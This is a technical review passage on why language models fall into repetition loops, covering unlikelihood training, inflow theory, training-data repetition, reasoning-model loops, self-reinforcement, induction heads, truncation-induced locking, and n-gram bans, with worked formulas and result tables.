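Welleck and colleagues argued that repetition comes from flaws in the model's probabilities, which the decoder only exposes, and that the likelihood loss causes these flaws for two reasons. First, the loss rewards a model for giving the correct token more probability, whether or not that token ends up ranked first, while greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. Second, the loss scores one token at a time after human text, so it never corrects the errors that build up when a model continues its own writing.

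They found that the model's top prediction repeats a recent word more often than human writers do, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A perfect model of the biased coin always ranks heads first, although only 60% of tosses are heads. Common words are likely both to be the top prediction and to have appeared already, so some gap would remain even if the model's probabilities were correct.

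Their proposed replacement, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to certain unwanted tokens. For position $t$ in a training text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \underbrace{-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}_{\text{likelihood}} \;\underbrace{-\,\alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)}_{\text{unlikelihood}}, \qquad C_t = \{x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}\} \setminus \{x_t\}$$

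The set $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the text so far is "the cat saw the dog and the" and the next word is "bird". The model gives "bird" a probability of 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 goes to words that have not appeared. The likelihood loss is 1.20, and with $\alpha = 1$ the penalty for "cat" adds 0.51. If training moves 0.3 from "cat" to new words that are also wrong, such as "fish", the likelihood loss stays at 1.20, but the total drops from 1.71 to 1.31. Unlike the likelihood loss, the unlikelihood loss penalizes wrong repeats more than wrong new words.

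This version still trains only on human text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage in which the model writes its own continuations. The model continues a prompt by greedy decoding, and each token $x_t$ that belongs to a repeated n-gram becomes the penalized token for its position:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{seq}}_t = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big), \qquad C_t = \begin{cases} \{x_t\} & \text{if } x_t \text{ is part of a repeated } n\text{-gram} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

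The second stage took only 1,500 training updates, about half with this loss and half with the first stage's loss. The table shows results on held-out Wikipedia text, where 0.6% of the four-token runs in human writing are repeats.

| Training | Repeated four-token runs, greedy | Repeated four-token runs, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
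| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Perplexity hardly changed. The same second stage reduced repetition in a pretrained GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%, again with little effect on how well it predicted human text. In comparisons of beam-search output, crowdworkers chose the model trained with both penalties over the likelihood-only model 82% of the time.

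These results show that two models can predict human text equally well and still differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves, so a low loss does not guarantee good generation. They don't show that the likelihood loss causes repetition, because a penalty on repeated tokens would reduce repetition whatever its cause.

### Words that many other words lead to

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause of repetition in language itself. They started with a Markov chain, a simplified generator that chooses each word based only on the previous one. With greedy decoding, the chain always follows a given word with the same next word. Because its vocabulary is finite, it must eventually repeat a word unless the text ends first, and from then on it loops.

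When the chain samples its words, some words are easier to return to than others. Fu and colleagues call the relevant quantity inflow. The inflow of word $j$ is the sum, over every word $i$ in the vocabulary, of the probability that $j$ comes next after $i$:

$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i p(j \mid i)$$

If "of" follows "dozens" with probability 0.9, "plenty" with 0.8 and "instead" with 0.7, these three words add 2.4 to its inflow. Inflow differs from frequency because a rare preceding word such as "dozens" counts as much as a common one. Repetitive text tends to contain common words, and Fu and colleagues argued that the reason is their high inflow rather than their frequency.

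To make this precise, they defined an average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The matrix $B$ holds the probability of moving from each word to each other word, leaving out the end of the text. A diagonal entry of $B^{2k}$ is the probability of being back at the starting word after $2k$ steps, which includes going around a loop of $k$ steps twice. The trace, tr, sums these entries over all words. $\zeta n$ is the average number of different words that can follow a word, so repetition is less probable when the chain has more ways to continue.

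Fu and colleagues then proved that, under a technical condition on $B$, $R$ is at most the overall size of the two-step matrix $B^2$ divided by the smallest gap for any word. A word's gap is the average number of possible successors minus the mean of the word's inflow and outflow over two steps. If many words lead to the same word, its gap shrinks and the upper limit on $R$ rises.

A higher limit allows more repetition but does not force it, so the theorem alone cannot show that inflow is the cause. The theorem also applies only loosely to neural generators. Fu and colleagues proved that their result carries over if the probabilities at each step differ from those of a Markov chain by small, independent random amounts, but a neural model's probabilities differ systematically because they depend on the whole text so far. A Markov chain gives a word the same probability on the tenth pass around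 a loop as on the first, while a language model gives it a higher probability as the loop repeats.

One useful prediction from the theory is that a higher temperature should reduce repetition, because it spreads probability over more words and so lowers the limit, while truncation at a fixed temperature should increase repetition slightly. Holtzman and colleagues' figures are consistent with the prediction about truncation. Repetitive endings made up 0.22% of texts without truncation, 0.36% with top-p sampling and 0.78% with top-k sampling at k = 40.

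Fu and colleagues' remedy, rebalanced encoding, merges a pair of words into a single token when the probability that the first leads to the second is above some threshold. "Involved in" becomes one token, so "involved" no longer adds to the inflow of "in". The merging repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds.

In translation, where repetition was already rare, rebalanced encoding lowered the share of repeated n-grams from 3.30% to 2.75%, while BLEU barely fell (35.2 to 35.0). A lower threshold reduced the share to 1.58%, but BLEU fell to 33.5. For a language model trained on Wikipedia, the share was 73.3% with greedy decoding, 19.1% with top-p sampling and 15.6% with rebalanced encoding plus sampling. Human raters gave rebalanced encoding 3.80 for overall quality, compared with 3.65 for top-p sampling and 3.64 for greedy decoding. Their scores for repetition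 ranged only from 3.34 to 3.40, even though greedy text repeated itself far more, so the ratings are weak evidence either way. One published sample generated with rebalanced encoding repeats in four successive sentences that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom, giving a date in 1971 each time.

Li and colleagues later tested whether inflow was what mattered. On Wikipedia text, a GPT-2 model with an ordinary vocabulary repeated 32.64% of its four-token runs. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which covered 31.1% of the words in the training text, reduced this to 28.35%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that recurred within a passage reduced it slightly further, to 27.12%, although these pairs covered only 8.1% of the words. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised it to 37.56%. Rebalanced encoding therefore seems to help mainly by removing repeated pairs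 from the training text.

### Repetition in the training text

That result supports Li and colleagues' own explanation that models learn to repeat from the ordinary, legitimate repetition in human writing. They first sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often pairs of words recurred, then divided each collection into six parts of equal length. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part and gave all the models from one collection the same test prompts. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. They also repeated pairs of words more than ten times as often as their training data did.

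The pattern was similar when Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the word pairs in its greedy output were repeats. Training on instructions and answers in which 5.5% of pairs were repeats lowered that to 15.1%, while training on a set made from Wikipedia, in which 10.3% were repeats, raised it from 47.8% to 54.1%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of repetition in the training data, since instructions differ from encyclopedia articles in many ways, and the most repetitive articles may differ from the others in subject and style.

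A third experiment changed only which tokens the model could attend to during training. The researchers searched each training passage for n-grams that occurred more than once and, with a probability of 0.6, hid all the copies from the model's attention. The model still had to predict every word under the ordinary likelihood loss, but it could not use a hidden copy to predict a later one. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens from another model. Both models had normal attention when they generated text. The table gives the share of repeated four-token runs in greedy output.

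| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated tokens hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.64% | 22.66% | 2.14% | 0.28% |
| Legal documents | 42.22% | 27.78% | 3.49% | 0.50% |
| Web pages | 67.91% | 52.30% | 11.10% | 0.61% |

This counts against Welleck and colleagues' explanation as they stated it, that the likelihood loss is enough to cause repetition. The model that could not rely on repeated tokens minimized the same loss on the same text but repeated very little. It also repeated less than a model trained with the token-level unlikelihood penalty, which repeated 22.88% of its four-token runs in Li and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text.

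The loss still matters. Hiding the repeated tokens raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 21.98 to 28.26, while hiding random tokens raised it only to 23.50. Earlier copies therefore help to predict human text, and a model trained for likelihood learns to use them, but only to the extent that copying lowers the loss on its training text.

Li and colleagues also sorted 300 examples of repetition by hand. About half served grammar, as with "of the". About a quarter were tied to the subject of the text, and the rest were phrases such as "pair of" for which English offers few alternatives. When they hid the earlier copies from a normal model, the probability it gave to the later copies dropped noticeably for subject-related words but hardly changed for the other two kinds. This suggests that models learn to look back mainly for names and topics.

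Their reanalysis of penalties on reused tokens is less decisive. They applied ScaleGrad, a training method similar to unlikelihood training, to all earlier tokens, to repeated tokens only, or to a random set of the same size. Repetition fell from 32.64% to 4.44%, 6.94% and 10.94% respectively. Targeting repeated tokens worked better than choosing tokens at random, but the random version still removed about two thirds of the repetition. Breaking a model's reliance on repeats is therefore not the only way to reduce looping.

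### Errors in what reasoning models learn

By 2023 repetition seemed to be fading, at least in large instruction-tuned models. It came back with reasoning models, which often restate the problem, return to an earlier step or start again during their long chains of reasoning. In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues argued that these models loop because they learn their training data imperfectly.

The evidence came from greedy answers to 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. DeepSeek's distilled versions of the Qwen model looped in 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. The OpenThinker3 models, which learned from the written reasoning of a larger model called QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters and 10% at 7 billion, while their teacher looped in 4%. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities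 exactly would loop just as often, so the difference must come from errors in learning. Most models also looped more on difficult problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of answers to the hardest problems and 13% of answers to the easiest.

#### A difficult step beside an easy one

Pipis and colleagues proposed that loops start when the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a step back is easy. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher restates the problem with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct next step, which is one of $n$ possible steps depending on the problem. A student that cannot tell which of the $n$ steps is correct has to use the same probabilities every time, $q_0$ for restating and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ for the possible steps. If the $n$ steps are equally common in the training data, its average loss is

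$$-\,p\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This is lowest when $q_0 = p$ and every $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student restates the problem with probability 0.3 and takes each possible step with probability 0.14. The teacher's most probable action is the correct step, at 0.7, but the student's is to restate the problem, so greedy decoding will choose that. The arithmetic is the same as for the parallel generator, except that the student spreads probability over actions instead of positions.

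To test this, they built an artificial task in which they knew every action. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered points. The points form a star, with a start point connected to a central root and five branches leading from the root, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the training walks move one point closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

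Only the root is difficult, because at every other point a single connection leads onward and the model can look it up in the list. At the root, the model has to choose among five connections, only one of which leads to the goal several steps later. Earlier research found that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice, even though the network is large enough to represent it. A greedy student that looked only at its current position would therefore go from the start to the root, jump back to the start, and repeat this forever.

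The researchers trained a network of about 85 million parameters whose input included the whole walk so far. With branches four steps long, it still alternated between the start and the root, and greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. With branches two steps long, the network learned which branch to take at the root, almost never looped and was nearly always right.

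Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping but did not teach the network which branch to choose. In a variant of the task where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 reached the goal 72.25% of the time, while a perfect learner would nearly always reach it. The network's walks averaged 67.4 steps instead of 24.6. Real reasoning models behaved similarly. At high temperatures the students rarely looped, but their answers were still longer than the teacher's.

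#### Small errors that persist

In a second version of the task, the root was no longer difficult. The training walk picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it had not found the goal. The network learned the correct probability for each branch, 0.2, with errors of around 0.05. Greedy decoding still returned to the same branches repeatedly, visiting the most visited one 11.84 times on average, and reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases.

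The small errors caused this damage because they persisted. A greedy decoder would try every branch in turn if the option ranked slightly above the others changed from one visit to the next, but the top-ranked option stayed the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits to the root. The network may have been copying its earlier choices, as Pipis and colleagues considered, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never selects, also stayed the same 60.29% of the time.

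This kind of looping was easier to fix. Sampling at any of the positive temperatures they tried brought accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as long as the teacher's. Changing the training data also worked. When the training walks slightly favoured untried branches, the network never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time.

#### Loops in real answers

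Pipis and colleagues found signs of both patterns in answers from the smallest OpenThinker3 model. On a problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, the model got stuck restating that each word's two letters are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the answer just before that loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. The student looped in all five greedy continuations and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check them for the key ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one of these ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

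On a problem about divisibility by 22, the same small model reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake that had caused it, several times in a row. This resembles the walks that kept returning to one wrong branch.

Researchers still have to infer that the artificial task matches real models, because in real text they can't list every action open to a model or measure the probability of each. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models don't fit the pattern of looping at hard steps, since they looped more often on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly announced that they would now present it.

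### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can hold at once because they concern different stages. Under greedy decoding, a loop can start only if the token that begins a repeat is the most probable one. Human writing repeats itself, which makes copying useful for prediction, so likelihood training teaches the model to copy. Imperfect learning weakens the alternatives by spreading their probability over steps that the model can't tell apart. The decoder then always picks the repeated text, even when its lead is small. This account combines results from different models and tasks, and no experiment traced the whole sequence in a single model.

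The explanations conflict only if one of them is taken as the whole cause. Fu and colleagues concluded that language itself causes repetition, but the OpenThinker3 models and their teacher loop at very different rates while producing the same kind of text in the same language. Repetition in the training data cannot be the whole cause either, because the two OpenThinker3 students learned from the same teacher, yet the smaller looped three times as often as the larger. Training data may still explain why reasoning models loop more than related instruction-tuned models, because written reasoning contains many restatements and fresh starts.

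Another possible cause is the network's copying mechanism. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites two studies that link these heads to the training text. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads, and Aoyama and Wilcox found in 2026 that the frequency of repeated word pairs determines whether the heads form. Training data and induction heads would then be successive parts of one explanation, although more repetition in the data doesn't simply lead to more copying.

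The same paper notes that researchers have to train their own models to show that training data causes repetition, so each study covers only a few models built to a single recipe. For example, Li and colleagues' strongest results come from GPT-2 models trained on fairly small collections of text, and they noted that their work still needed testing on larger models and datasets.

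## Why a loop, once started, keeps going

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found that each copy of a sentence makes the next copy more probable, an effect they called self-reinforcement. This helps explain why a model keeps writing the same sentence until it runs out of tokens. Copying habits and weak alternatives can explain the first repeat but not the many that follow, especially since repeats are rare in the training data. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text behind many of these experiments repeat the one before.

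### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times and fed the result to a 16-layer network trained on Wikipedia. They recorded the probability the network gave to each token in that text and compared the same token across copies. With "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

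The researchers repeated each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. For each copy, they calculated the average probability of its tokens, the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy, and the share that were also the network's top prediction. Greedy decoding would choose the tokens that were the top prediction.

In all three collections, more than 90% of tokens became more probable after a single earlier copy. This figure counts even tiny increases, so it doesn't mean that greedy decoding would already repeat the sentence. But the other two measures also rose almost without interruption as copies accumulated, then levelled off near a ceiling. The effect also occurred with random strings, so it does not require a sentence that makes sense.

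Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and further with repetition. Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by the average probability of their tokens on first appearance. The groups that started higher also ended higher, both in average probability and in the share of tokens that greedy decoding would choose.

This makes greedy decoding prone to loops for two reasons. It tends to write the kind of sentences that reinforce themselves most strongly, and it can only pick the top prediction, even when that continues the loop. Sampling writes less probable sentences, and it can also break a repeat partway through by picking a different word. The current sentence then no longer matches the earlier copies, so they do less to raise the probability of the old continuation.

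### Training a model to lose interest in repeats

Xu and colleagues used the same artificial repeats as a remedy, which they named DITTO. They picked a random sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the network's 1,536-token limit, and trained the network to give each copy less probability than the one before. If $p_{n,l}$ is the probability of the $l$-th token in the $n$-th repeat, the loss is

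$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\big(1 - |\,p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l}\,|\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.5 for open-ended writing. If a token had a probability of 0.6 in the previous copy, its target in the next copy is 0.3, where the loss is zero. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.22 because it is below the target. Training treats the previous copy's probability as fixed, so the network cannot reduce the loss by raising that probability.

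The fine-tuning took 10,000 updates, split equally between this loss and ordinary likelihood training. The table compares greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages, including those from Xu and colleagues' own run of the two-stage unlikelihood training described earlier. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-token runs | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
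|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO left far more short repeats than unlikelihood training, but its text was closer to human writing. Crowdworkers preferred DITTO's text to the likelihood-only model's in 84% of comparisons and to the unlikelihood model's in 65%. Xu and colleagues noted that the unlikelihood model's continuations were often irrelevant to the opening passage.

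In a repeat of the 100-copy test on the retrained models, token probabilities still rose with each copy after unlikelihood training but dropped quickly after DITTO. A model can therefore repeat itself less often and still have the feedback that sustains a loop.

In one variation, the researchers penalized only probabilities above the target. The network learned to give any repeat a probability near zero after one copy, and MAUVE fell to 0.66. Some repetition is necessary, and the network no longer allowed for it. In another variation, they shortened the artificial repeats to 150 tokens, and the probabilities fell at first but gradually rose again in longer texts.

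### Attention that copies

Xu and colleagues did not explain what inside the network produces the effect. The usual explanation is induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described as pairs of attention heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Each network layer has many attention heads, and each head collects information from earlier tokens in its own way.

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the stored information for "sat" includes "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to tokens whose record matches "cat". It therefore attends to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, and the process continues to the end of the sentence. *On the Emergence of Induction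 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this takes two layers because "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common at the start.

This rule works for any tokens, whatever they mean, which may be why Xu and colleagues' random strings reinforced themselves. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated random sequences. Each additional copy also adds another earlier place where the same token followed the same words.

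The evidence that these heads do the copying is strongest for small networks, which Olsson and colleagues could take apart and alter. For large ones they relied mainly on correlations. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested the idea differently, by training a model with a loss that ignored every token an induction head could have predicted correctly, so that training did not reward this kind of copying. The model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and a stricter version of the loss lowered it by 89%. The model was also worse at continuing repeated passages of Wikipedia. These results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that a model repeats itself much less if it can't see earlier copies during training, but they don't show how often the model would loop in its own writing.

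Other parts of the network are also involved. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) located individual units that respond to repetition and compared their positions with those of induction heads. In Gemma-2B the two were concentrated in some of the same layers, but in Pythia and LLaMA models their positions did not match well. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make models generate needlessly long text, describes later work that places many of these units downstream of induction heads, where they strengthen the copying signal.

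Switching off the induction heads that copy earlier text is risky because models also use them to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats reducing repetition while preserving this ability as the main problem for any such intervention.

### Different loops, different mechanisms

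Two loops with identical text can have different internal causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this in *Repetitions are not all alike*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the model continue them by greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the repeated text, written out twice. Both prompts led to the same loop, so differences inside the model could not come from differences in its output.

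After the natural openings, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the start. After the copied text, their probability began much lower and rose sharply at about the second repetition. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept only natural openings that had already led to a loop.

The attention heads also differed between the two kinds of loop. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into token probabilities and checked whether it favoured the token that continued the loop or the strongest alternative. Two heads favoured the loop after both kinds of prompt, but after natural openings they reached full strength only at the second repetition. Another head was strongly active only in the natural loops, and a fourth only in the copied ones. In the natural loops, many heads each contributed a little to the repetition and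 none clearly opposed it. In the copied loops, a few heads contributed most of the effect, and several others opposed it more strongly with each repetition.

Mahaut and Franzon suggested that one process may start a loop and another may then continue it. Two identical passages in ordinary text are enough to activate the copying heads. This would fit both the separate explanations for how loops start and Xu and colleagues' finding that any repeated text reinforces itself.

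The evidence for distinct mechanisms is only suggestive. The researchers measured what each head's output favoured, but they did not disable heads to see whether the loops stopped. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The researchers had to run the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, at reduced numerical precision.

With top-p sampling, when the prompt already contained several copies, the model continued the loop almost word for word, even at high values of p. In natural loops, it also kept repeating, but often repeated something else. A remedy that breaks up one loop can therefore fail to prevent another.

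### The chance that a loop survives

Chen and Wang calculated the chance that a loop ends once it has started. While the loop continues, the text can only be the same span repeated, so every probability along the way is fixed. Researchers can compute them all from one pass of the network over the repeated text.

Let $Q_j$ be the probability that the model, with $j$ copies already written, completes another one. A loop with $k$ copies then survives at least $m$ more with probability

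$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

If each copy has a 0.99 chance of leading to another, the loop continues for 100 more copies with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. That probability is about 1 in 38,000 if the chance per copy is 0.9, and about 90% if it is 0.999.

Each $Q_j$ is the product of the probabilities that the sampler picks the loop token at each position in the span. For a 20-token sentence, $Q_j$ reaches 0.99 only if the token probabilities average about 0.9995. If they averaged 0.99, $Q_j$ would be 0.82, and the chance of 100 more copies would be about 2 in a billion. Long loops therefore need near certainty at every token, which self-reinforcement can produce.

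A loop can last forever even if the model could leave it at every step, provided the chance of escape falls fast enough. Suppose that chance is 10% during the next copy, 5% during the one after, and keeps halving. The loop then has an 81% chance of never ending. Chen and Wang proved the general rule that a loop may last forever if the escape probabilities over all future copies add up to a finite total, and will certainly end if they do not.

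After 200 repetitions, with no truncation and no change of temperature, the median chance of escaping the loop during one copy was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. If these rates stayed constant, a loop in Llama-3.2-3B would almost certainly end within 100 more copies, while a loop in Qwen3-8B would have a 98% chance of lasting through all of them.

### How truncation removes the exit

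Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked if the sampler picks the loop token with probability exactly 1. If every position in the span is locked and stays locked, the model repeats the loop until it reaches its length limit. Sampling from all tokens never locks a position, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The smallest chance of escape Chen and Wang measured at a single position was about 2 in 10 trillion.

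Truncation can reduce the chance of leaving a loop to zero. If the loop token has a probability of 0.93, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only that token and discards the 7% of probability that would have ended the loop. If the loop token had a probability of 0.89, the sampler would have to keep at least one alternative.

For any top-p threshold above one half, then, a position is locked exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. With a lower threshold, a token could reach it without being the most probable. If the threshold were 0.4, for example, the loop token could have probability 0.45 and another token 0.55, and the sampler would keep only the other token. A fixed penalty on the loop token raises the probability needed for a lock but does not make a lock impossible.

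Min-p sampling, a newer method, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. A loop is locked, meaning no other token can be sampled, when the second most probable token falls below that cutoff. With a fraction of 0.1, a loop token at 0.8 sets the cutoff at 0.08, so a second-ranked token at 0.05 is excluded. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would still allow it. Greedy decoding locks the loop as soon as the loop token is the most probable.

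The unlikely tokens that truncation removes to keep a text on course are, inside a loop, the only way out.

#### Temperature and the order of steps

Temperature affects locking only if the software applies it before truncation. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, truncates first. A locked position then has only one token left, and no temperature can bring the others back. The Transformers library applies temperature first, so a temperature below 1 can raise the loop token's probability above the threshold.

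The odds of the loop token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. If a single other token holds all the remaining probability, a temperature of $\tau$ raises these odds to the power $1/\tau$. A threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9. At a temperature of 0.7, the original odds need only be $9^{0.7}$, or about 4.7, which is a probability of 0.823. At a temperature of 0.6, a probability of 0.79 is enough.

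A loop locks in even more easily when many unlikely alternatives share the remaining probability, because a low temperature shrinks small probabilities the most. A loop token at 0.75 with 25 alternatives at 0.01 each rises to 0.95 at a temperature of 0.7, and top-p at 0.9 then removes all 25. Lowering the temperature, which is common advice for stable output, therefore also makes it easier for a model to get trapped in a loop.

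### How often real models lock

Chen and Wang measured these effects in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. They took sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia, wrote their own dialogue lines, list items and pieces of code, and repeated each one up to 200 times. Xu and colleagues' finding held for these newer models. The probability of the typical token rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models.

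In all eleven models, the typical token's probability passed the top-p threshold after one repetition. A whole span takes longer to lock, because sampling can still leave the loop at a single uncertain token. Half of the sentences had every token above 0.9 after 5 repetitions in one model and 71 in another, with the other models in between. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before truncation made the final lock begin earlier in every model.

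For each model, the table shows the share of 150 test spans that were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. The seven models not listed were at 99% or 100% in every column with truncation.

| Model | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0% | 88% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
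| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |

These figures follow from the models' probabilities. On four models, Chen and Wang compared the rules for top-p and min-p with an exact calculation at about 160,000 positions per model, and found no disagreement. But the researchers supplied the repeated text, so the table shows what would happen to a loop that had already run for a long time, not how often models get that far by themselves.

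Chen and Wang had two models write 360 answers each to prompts that asked for structured output such as tables, lists and data records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, which include truncation and a temperature of 0.6, 59 of Qwen3-4B's answers and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the limit. They then removed truncation and kept the temperature at 0.6, so that no position could lock. Even so, 53 of Qwen3-4B's answers and 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the limit.

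A loop can therefore last through a long output even if each copy has a small chance of ending it. A 10-token record fits into 3,000 tokens 300 times. If the chance of escape is 0.1% per copy, the loop continues through all 300 copies 74% of the time. Low temperature helps make the chance of escape that small. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with a 1% chance of ending the loop drops to about 0.05% if the only other candidate is the token that continues the loop.

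Raising the temperature to 1, still without truncation, reduced looping more than removing truncation had. The number of answers that looped to the limit fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and to none for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama's answers contained only 47% of the items that the prompts asked for, compared with 66% under the recommended settings. Qwen3-4B's share rose from 34% to 40%, since so many of its earlier answers had been lost to loops.

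## Hard bans and graded penalties on reused text

Some decoding rules lower the scores of tokens that would repeat text the model has already written, whereas sampling settings such as temperature apply equally to all tokens. A hard ban gives a repeating token a probability of zero. A graded penalty lowers its logit, so the model can still choose the token if it is probable enough. Neither kind changes the network, so a developer can add either to a trained model and remove it later. The rules differ mainly in what counts as a repeat and in whether the penalty keeps growing as a loop continues.

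### Banning repeated trigrams

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that the human-written summaries in their two news datasets almost never contain the same trigram twice. So during beam search, their decoder gives zero probability to any token that would complete a trigram already in the summary. The rule applies only during generation, not training.

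In general, a ban on n-grams excludes the following set of tokens at position $t$ of an output $y$:

$$B_t = \{\,v : (y_{t-n+1}, \ldots, y_{t-1}, v) \text{ already occurs in } y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}\,\}$$

The decoder can keep a lookup table that lists, for each run of $n-1$ tokens, the tokens that have followed it, so it doesn't have to search the whole text at every step. For a trigram ban, the decoder looks up the last two tokens, sets the probability of every token listed there to zero, chooses a token from the rest, and adds one new entry to the table.

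Suppose beam search is keeping two partial summaries, and each word or full stop is one token. The first is "the mayor opened the bridge on Monday. the mayor", with a log probability of −6.0. The second is "the bridge opened on Monday. the mayor", with a log probability of −6.4.

The first summary has ten tokens, and so eight trigrams. Its table lists "opened" after "the mayor", "the" after "mayor opened", and so on. It also lists "the" after "Monday" followed by a full stop, because the rule ignores sentence boundaries. The summary now ends in "the mayor", so the decoder bans "opened". The second summary ends in the same two words, but they have not occurred in it before, so its table has no entry for them and "opened" stays available. The table below shows the four best continuations.

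| Summary | Next word | Probability | Score without the ban | Score with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "opened" | 0.60 | −6.51 | banned |
| First | "said" | 0.25 | −7.39 | −7.39 |
| Second | "said" | 0.50 | −7.09 | −7.09 |
| Second | "opened" | 0.30 | −7.60 | −7.60 |

Without the ban, beam search would keep the first summary with "opened" and the second with "said". With the ban, the first summary must use the less probable "said" instead, so it ranks below the second. A ban can therefore change which text ranks highest as well as replace a single word.

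The table assumes that the decoder leaves the other probabilities unchanged. When a model samples its words, software usually applies the ban before the softmax, which then rescales the remaining probabilities. In the first summary, this would raise the probability of "said" from 0.25 to 0.63.

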